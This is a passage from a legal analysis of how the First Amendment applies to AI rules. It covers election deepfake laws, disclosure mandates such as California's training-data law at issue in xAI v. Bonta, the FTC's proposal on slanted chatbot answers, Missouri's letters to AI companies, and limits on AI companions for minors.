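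California's main argument is that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because they must remove any post that meets the definition, which leaves them no editorial choice. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids taking away that choice, and that platforms would still have to judge what counts as deceptive or as satire. X Corp.'s argument is stronger. If California were right, a state could avoid Section 230 by making its removal orders absolute.

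Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that represents Rumble, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, wants the Ninth Circuit to hold that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, but the court can affirm without doing so. A win for California would end the state's promise not to enforce the law and reopen the constitutional claims. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supports the challengers. Kazaryan used to work for TechFreedom, but the brief is not evidence of her own view.

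### Minnesota and Hawaii

Minnesota and Texas have made some election deepfakes a crime. Even resharing one might be a crime in Minnesota, Reason warns. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, sued to block the state's law. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Political Deepfakes and Elections* recounts that the case attracted attention because an expert witness for the state had used ChatGPT to write his submission. The submission cited articles that did not exist, and the judge excluded it.

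Even so, the judge refused in January 2025 to block Minnesota's law while the case continued. She found that Kohls had no standing because he labelled his videos as parody, which the statute did not cover. Franson had waited 16 months to sue, which undercut her claim that she needed urgent relief. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, so Minnesota's success gives little indication of how the law would fare under strict scrutiny.

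On January 30, 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked Hawaii's Act 191, which made it a crime to recklessly distribute a deepfake that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, unless it had a clearly visible disclaimer. The Babylon Bee had sued along with Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident who wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels". Calvert (2026) reports in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* that Park's reasoning was much like Mendez's. She accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest but found that it had less restrictive options, including crowd-sourced fact-checking, a public database of deceptive content and lessons in spotting fakes.

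### What Kazaryan's rule implies

Kazaryan does not appear to have commented publicly on any of California's three laws by name, though her colleague Jeff Kosseff has criticised AB 2839. Her general rule can still be applied fairly clearly to two of them. AB 2839 is content-based, so she would apply strict scrutiny, as Mendez did. AB 2655 overrides a platform's editorial discretion and also conflicts with Section 230.

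AB 2355 is harder to assess on Kazaryan's view. It compels speech, which counts against it, but she asks only that AI speech be treated the same as other speech, and courts already let states require disclosures in campaign advertising. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that political advertisements name whoever is responsible for them. A state could argue that an AI disclosure is no different. An opponent could answer that an AI label casts doubt on the message, whereas naming a sponsor tells voters who is speaking.

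The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act is a test of how far Kazaryan's reasoning extends beyond politics. The law, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Kazaryan's premises seem to lead to different conclusions about the criminal ban and the removal requirement.

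The criminal ban is content-based, but it has a much better chance of surviving strict scrutiny than AB 2839 had. It protects an identifiable person from an injury to her privacy that no reply can undo. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a state ban on sharing real intimate images without consent. The removal duty is more like AB 2655. It sets a short deadline and protects platforms that remove too much in good faith, which gives them good reason to delete content before checking it. Section 230 doesn't block the duty, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statute. Someone who accepts Kazaryan's argument could therefore support the ban and still object to how platforms must enforce it.

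### Can counter-speech answer a late fake?

Defenders of election deepfake laws say that a realistic fake does more than state a falsehood. In its brief to Mendez, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating officials and against using someone's likeness without permission. The comparison fits cloned voices well, because whoever makes one takes a candidate's identity as well as lying about her. It does not justify the rest of AB 2839, such as its rules on pictures of voting machines, and the group conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than the laws it was compared with. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, has called for disclaimers on AI-made political advertisements so that voters can judge what they are seeing. Requiring disclaimers restricts less speech than a ban, but people set on deceiving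 voters are the least likely to comply.

The courts' preferred alternative is counter-speech, or answering a falsehood with the truth. The experts in the California cases disagreed about how well it works. California's expert said that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter and can lead people not to vote. John Ayers, an expert for the plaintiffs, pointed to tools already in use, such as X's Community Notes, which let users attach corrections to posts. Christopher Lucas, another expert for the plaintiffs, said studies had found deepfakes to have small effects, if any, compared with false text. California's expert agreed that research on the effects of deepfakes was limited.

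This evidence weakens California's case because the state has the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that deepfakes released late in a campaign are harmless. An effect that is small on average could still decide a close race, and a correction can help only the voters who see it in time.

The doctrine allows for this. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that more speech is the remedy "if there be time" to expose a falsehood. There was plenty of time in Kohls's case, since Newsom denounced the video within two days, more than three months before the vote.

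Suppose instead that on the Sunday evening before a Tuesday election, someone anonymously posts a fake recording of Dana Holt telling an aide that the hospital is finished. Nothing about it suggests a joke. Counter-speech is a weak remedy here. Holt can deny the recording on Monday, but voters would expect a guilty candidate to deny it too, and reporters may need days to establish that it is fake.

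California's laws would not have helped much more. AB 2655 protects candidates for federal and state office, so its rule on candidate deepfakes would not cover a mayoral candidate like Holt. Even in a race for governor, a platform that received a report immediately would have until Tuesday morning to respond and until Wednesday evening to remove the recording, after the polls had closed. A damages suit would take longer. The threat of a suit might deter an identifiable local activist with assets, but it would be unlikely to deter someone posting anonymously from abroad.

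The New Hampshire robocalls came two days before the primary, and the state attorney general's office warned voters about them the next day. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant behind them $6 million under existing rules against disguising a caller's number. Officials did both without a deepfake law, although nobody knows how many voters heard the call and missed the warning.

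A state would have a stronger case for a law limited to the last few days of a campaign and to realistic fakes that their makers intend people to believe. Kazaryan's rule would allow such a law only if the state proved that counter-speech fails in those days. Arizona has a less restrictive law that lets candidates ask a court to declare that a recording is a digital impersonation. A judge's finding would carry more weight with voters than Holt's own denial if it came before they voted.

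## Disclosure mandates and government pressure on chatbot answers

A disclosure law is usually easier to defend than a ban, because the speaker can still deliver his message and the audience gets more information. Kazaryan does not rule such laws out, but she writes in her explainer that labelling and disclosure requirements for AI-generated content must be narrowly tailored. Courts sometimes require less. They have three tests for compelled speech, and the choice of test often decides the case.

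### Three tests for compelled speech

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech in general | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

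The second and third tests take their names from Supreme Court cases. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Court struck down a New York ban on advertising that promoted electricity use. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose the costs, since he had little legitimate interest in hiding a plain fact about his own service.

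Kazaryan's rule matches the first two tests but is stricter than *Zauderer*, so it sets a higher bar for some commercial labels than current law does. But courts have been moving in her direction, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). Judges used to review most factual disclosures by businesses under *Zauderer*. Then, in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is a controversial topic.

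Businesses have since argued that many other facts are controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's notice about radiation from mobile phones. But courts later rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risks.

The closest precedent for AI companies is the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned a different law from the deepfake statute that X Corp. later challenged. California required social media companies to report on how they handled hate speech, racism, misinformation and similar categories. The trial judge allowed this under *Zauderer*. The appeals judges applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports, because companies would have to take positions on some of the most disputed subjects in politics.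 According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the appeals judges also suggested that a state could require a company to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

### A label on every AI-made image

Suppose a state requires a visible "Made with AI" label on every AI-generated image, and the bus driver from the mayoral race posts an AI picture of Dana Holt padlocking an emergency room. His post isn't commercial, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The state could say it wants to prevent deception, but its rule would also cover images that deceive no one, such as a dragon on a birthday card. A rule limited to realistic images of real people would be much narrower, but when applied to satire it would still face the objection that defeated California's label in the Kohls case.

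A furniture shop that advertises a sofa with an AI picture has a much weaker case against the labeling rule. The picture is commercial speech, buyers may take it for a photograph, and the label corrects that impression. *Zauderer* fits well here, and the rule would probably survive as applied to the shop.

Even the shop could reasonably object to the wording. Phone cameras use AI to sharpen ordinary photographs, so the state would have to decide how much alteration counts, and a label on a lightly retouched photograph could itself mislead people. A state could instead make developers embed a hidden marker that software can read. That would interfere less with the picture's message, but someone determined to deceive people could try to remove the marker.

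### California's training-data law

Requiring a company to publish a summary of its training data raises a different problem from requiring it to label images, because the company must describe its own product. Kazaryan's rule concerns AI-generated content and does not directly address this requirement. The main test is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

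Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argued that California was compelling it to speak, that the law was unconstitutionally vague, and that publishing trade secrets would destroy its property. On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his order.

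Bernal concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models on the market. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model's training included medical data. xAI objected that California really wanted to expose "biases" in the data and so influence what xAI's models say. Bernal replied that the language about biases came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulates outputs.

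He then applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, although xAI had pointed to *Zauderer* as the standard at this stage. He thought the required facts might well be uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he found that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he left open whether evidence would show that they were of little use or that California was asking for too much. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to win. He found the vagueness claim weaker, since xAI had used "dataset", the word it called unclear, without difficulty throughout its complaint.

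Bernal's distinction between this law and the one in *X Corp.* is sound, because a company can say that a dataset came from a licensed news archive without having to define racism. The commercial speech ruling is more vulnerable. AB 2013 also covers models that people can use for free, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download. A student who gives away a modified model is not obviously taking part in a market. Bernal did not have to consider such cases, because xAI challenged the law only as applied to itself.

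California could also run into trouble over how useful the summaries are. OpenAI's summary lists broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. A summary this general reveals little to competitors, but it also does little to help customers decide whether to trust the model. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful but would strengthen xAI's claims about burden and trade secrets.

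### The appeal in *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and asked for strict scrutiny. California answered that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), and that a lenient test should apply. The state also argues that the summaries help people see where a system's biases might come from. That is a reasonable thing for a customer to want to know, but it gives xAI a chance to revive the argument about bias that Bernal rejected.

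The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, supported the state in a brief on July 22. According to the institute's summary in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued for a relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and said that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. Stephany Kim, a legal fellow at the institute, said in its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know".

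Like Kazaryan's argument about the right to receive information, this argument starts from the interests of readers and customers, but it supports regulation. The two arguments are partly compatible. A right to receive what a developer is willing to say does not by itself include a right to make the developer say more. But courts protect advertising largely because it informs customers, so they have some reason to be lenient toward commercial speech rules that give customers more facts. That reasoning supports requiring a company to disclose the sources of a dataset, but not its opinion on immigration.

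The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The law's list of topics is not exhaustive. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his court. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so it may not settle whether the law is constitutional.

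The test the judges choose could still matter more than the result. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. New York and Illinois have passed related laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could bring down such laws. The title overstates the danger. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there might find it persuasive. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief against xAI, also worries that if companies keep asking courts to suspend these laws, the public could lose information while models rapidly become more capable.

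SB 53 is probably harder to defend than AB 2013 because assessing catastrophic risk involves judgement, while the size of a dataset is a fact. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online businesses report on risks to children, reasoning that it required them "to opine on" harmful content. California could answer that a safety framework is a company's existing policy, and the judges in *X Corp.* seemed willing to let a state require disclosure of such policies. That argument is stronger for the framework than for disclosures about particular risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, tie them to the product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

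### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about chatbot answers. Under the statement, a company could violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, by distorting its system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal. President Trump had ordered a statement of this kind in December 2025 to address state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs".

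According to *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC's proposal quotes marketing material to show that companies have presented their chatbots as tools that give the best answer they can. The FTC reasons that a company breaks this promise if it secretly steers a model away from a correct answer, even if it is trying to obey a state law. The FTC accuses Colorado's AI Act of pushing companies to advance the state's ideological aims, and argues that federal law overrides such a statute where the two conflict.

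According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), companies could avoid liability by repeatedly and conspicuously disclosing that their systems put certain objectives ahead of what users ask for and expect.

The first of Kazaryan's three main objections in her comment to the FTC is that the agency would be judging ideology. The proposal does not define "ideological objectives", and she says it singles out particular political views for suspicion. To enforce it, officials would have to decide which answers to contested questions were true and which were slanted. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, likewise object to the government making itself "the arbiter of truth".

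This is her strongest point, but it does not defeat every case the FTC might bring. Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot never takes sides in elections, but the chatbot has a hidden instruction to praise Holt and disparage her opponent. The FTC could prove deception by comparing the advertisement with the instruction, without deciding whether Holt would be a good mayor. The case would be very different if the company had promised only "helpful answers" and an official thought the chatbot was too kind to Holt.

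Kazaryan's second objection allows for this difference. She accepts that the FTC can act against "concrete, material, falsifiable claims in commercial speech". But she argues that it cannot treat aspirational marketing as a guarantee that a model pursues only the user's objectives, especially when the company warns that answers may be wrong. She is right about vague slogans. The warnings support her argument less, because telling customers that a chatbot makes mistakes does not tell them that the company has slanted it on purpose.

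She adds that calling an enforcement theory "fraud" does not remove constitutional limits, and cites *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003). The Supreme Court did make that point, but it also let Illinois pursue fundraisers for misleading donors about where their money went. The case therefore supports Kazaryan's objection to a theory built on general impressions, but also FTC action against a company that lied about something specific.

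The FTC's preferred remedy is compelled speech if a company must use it to avoid prosecution. Where a specific claim has misled customers, *Zauderer* gives the agency its best chance of defending a corrective disclosure. But many companies would dispute that their models put ideology ahead of truth. Requiring them to say so would hardly be "uncontroversial", and a court might well apply a stricter test.

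Her third objection is that the statement would chill speech even though it is not binding. She predicts that companies that fear liability will adjust their systems to suit whichever administration is in power. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which she does not cite, is the best precedent for her argument. In that case, a Rhode Island commission with no power to punish anyone sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that the notices amounted to unconstitutional censorship. Unlike the commission, the FTC has enforcement powers, but its proposal addresses a whole industry and does not list forbidden answers. Under *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a company that sued before any enforcement would also need to show more than a subjective chill.

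In a press release from The Future of Free Speech (2026), Kazaryan said that the FTC's proposal "condemns state efforts to dictate AI outputs, then claims that very power". The criticism is fair if the FTC judges the answers themselves, but less fair to a case about a false advertisement, because the company could correct the advertisement without changing its chatbot. The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final statement since.

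### Andrew Bailey's letters and the line between persuasion and coercion

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had tried a similar theory a year earlier over chatbots' answers to one question. In July 2025, he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, alleging that their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. He suggested that this might be a deceptive business practice, since the companies presented their products as free from bias. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that he demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a curated response, which could cover almost everything about how a company trains a model.

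Kazaryan and Haek, her colleague at The Future of Free Speech, called this jawboning and said it was inconsistent with Bailey's earlier position. His name headed a 2023 complaint that accused the Biden administration of using threats to make social media companies suppress speech, but he was now using his own office against what he called a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President".

Officials may criticise a chatbot as harshly as they like. Bailey could have called the ranking absurd, published his own and urged Missourians to use another product. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views on guns, and had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a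 First Amendment violation, because an official may not threaten to use her legal powers to make a private company punish or suppress speech on her behalf. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's tone, her authority over the company, whether the company understood her words as a threat and whether she mentioned consequences.

Bailey's letters look coercive by these standards. He could enforce Missouri's consumer protection law, he suggested that the companies might have broken it, and his press release complained about criticism of a particular politician. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that this power did not entitle him to threaten an investigation to change how chatbots rank the president. An attorney general may investigate real fraud, but a ranking of presidents by antisemitism is largely a matter of opinion,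 and it is hard to see what factual promise the companies had broken. Kazaryan's case against Bailey is stronger than her case against the FTC's proposal as a whole, because he was plainly targeting a political opinion.

Even a good legal argument needs a plaintiff who has standing and is willing to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), which grew out of the 2023 complaint, the Supreme Court ruled that the states and social media users lacked standing because they had not shown that federal pressure caused their injuries. Chatbot users would face the same difficulty if a model's answers about the president quietly became more polite. The companies would find it easier to sue, but OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, warned that the formal rule matters little when companies have political reasons to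 appease officials. Document demands also give officials a way to find embarrassing emails, even if they never win a case.

### The GUARD Act and AI companions for minors

The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would restrict chatbots more directly by limiting minors' access to AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. The Future of Free Speech lists two news articles about the bill that cite Kazaryan. In their headlines, The Hill reports that a Senate panel has advanced the bill, and Reason warns that the bill could lead to widespread ID checks online.

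Sewell Setzer's death, the subject of the *Garcia* lawsuit, shows why legislators might want to act. A disclosure would be weak protection for a child like him, because a 14-year-old can read that a character is artificial and still be attached to it. Parents may also not know about the conversations. These are good reasons to consider stronger protection for children than a label.

A service cannot exclude children without finding out who is a child, and most ways of doing so require adults to prove their age too. An adult who must show identification before talking to a chatbot has a complaint similar to that of Corliss Lamont, who objected to making an official request for his mail. He may also worry more about identifying himself than a visitor to an ordinary website would, since people tell companion chatbots about their health, marriages and loneliness. A rule requiring services to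 disable romantic or sexual role-play for users they already know to be minors would need fewer identity checks, but it would miss any child who lied about his age.
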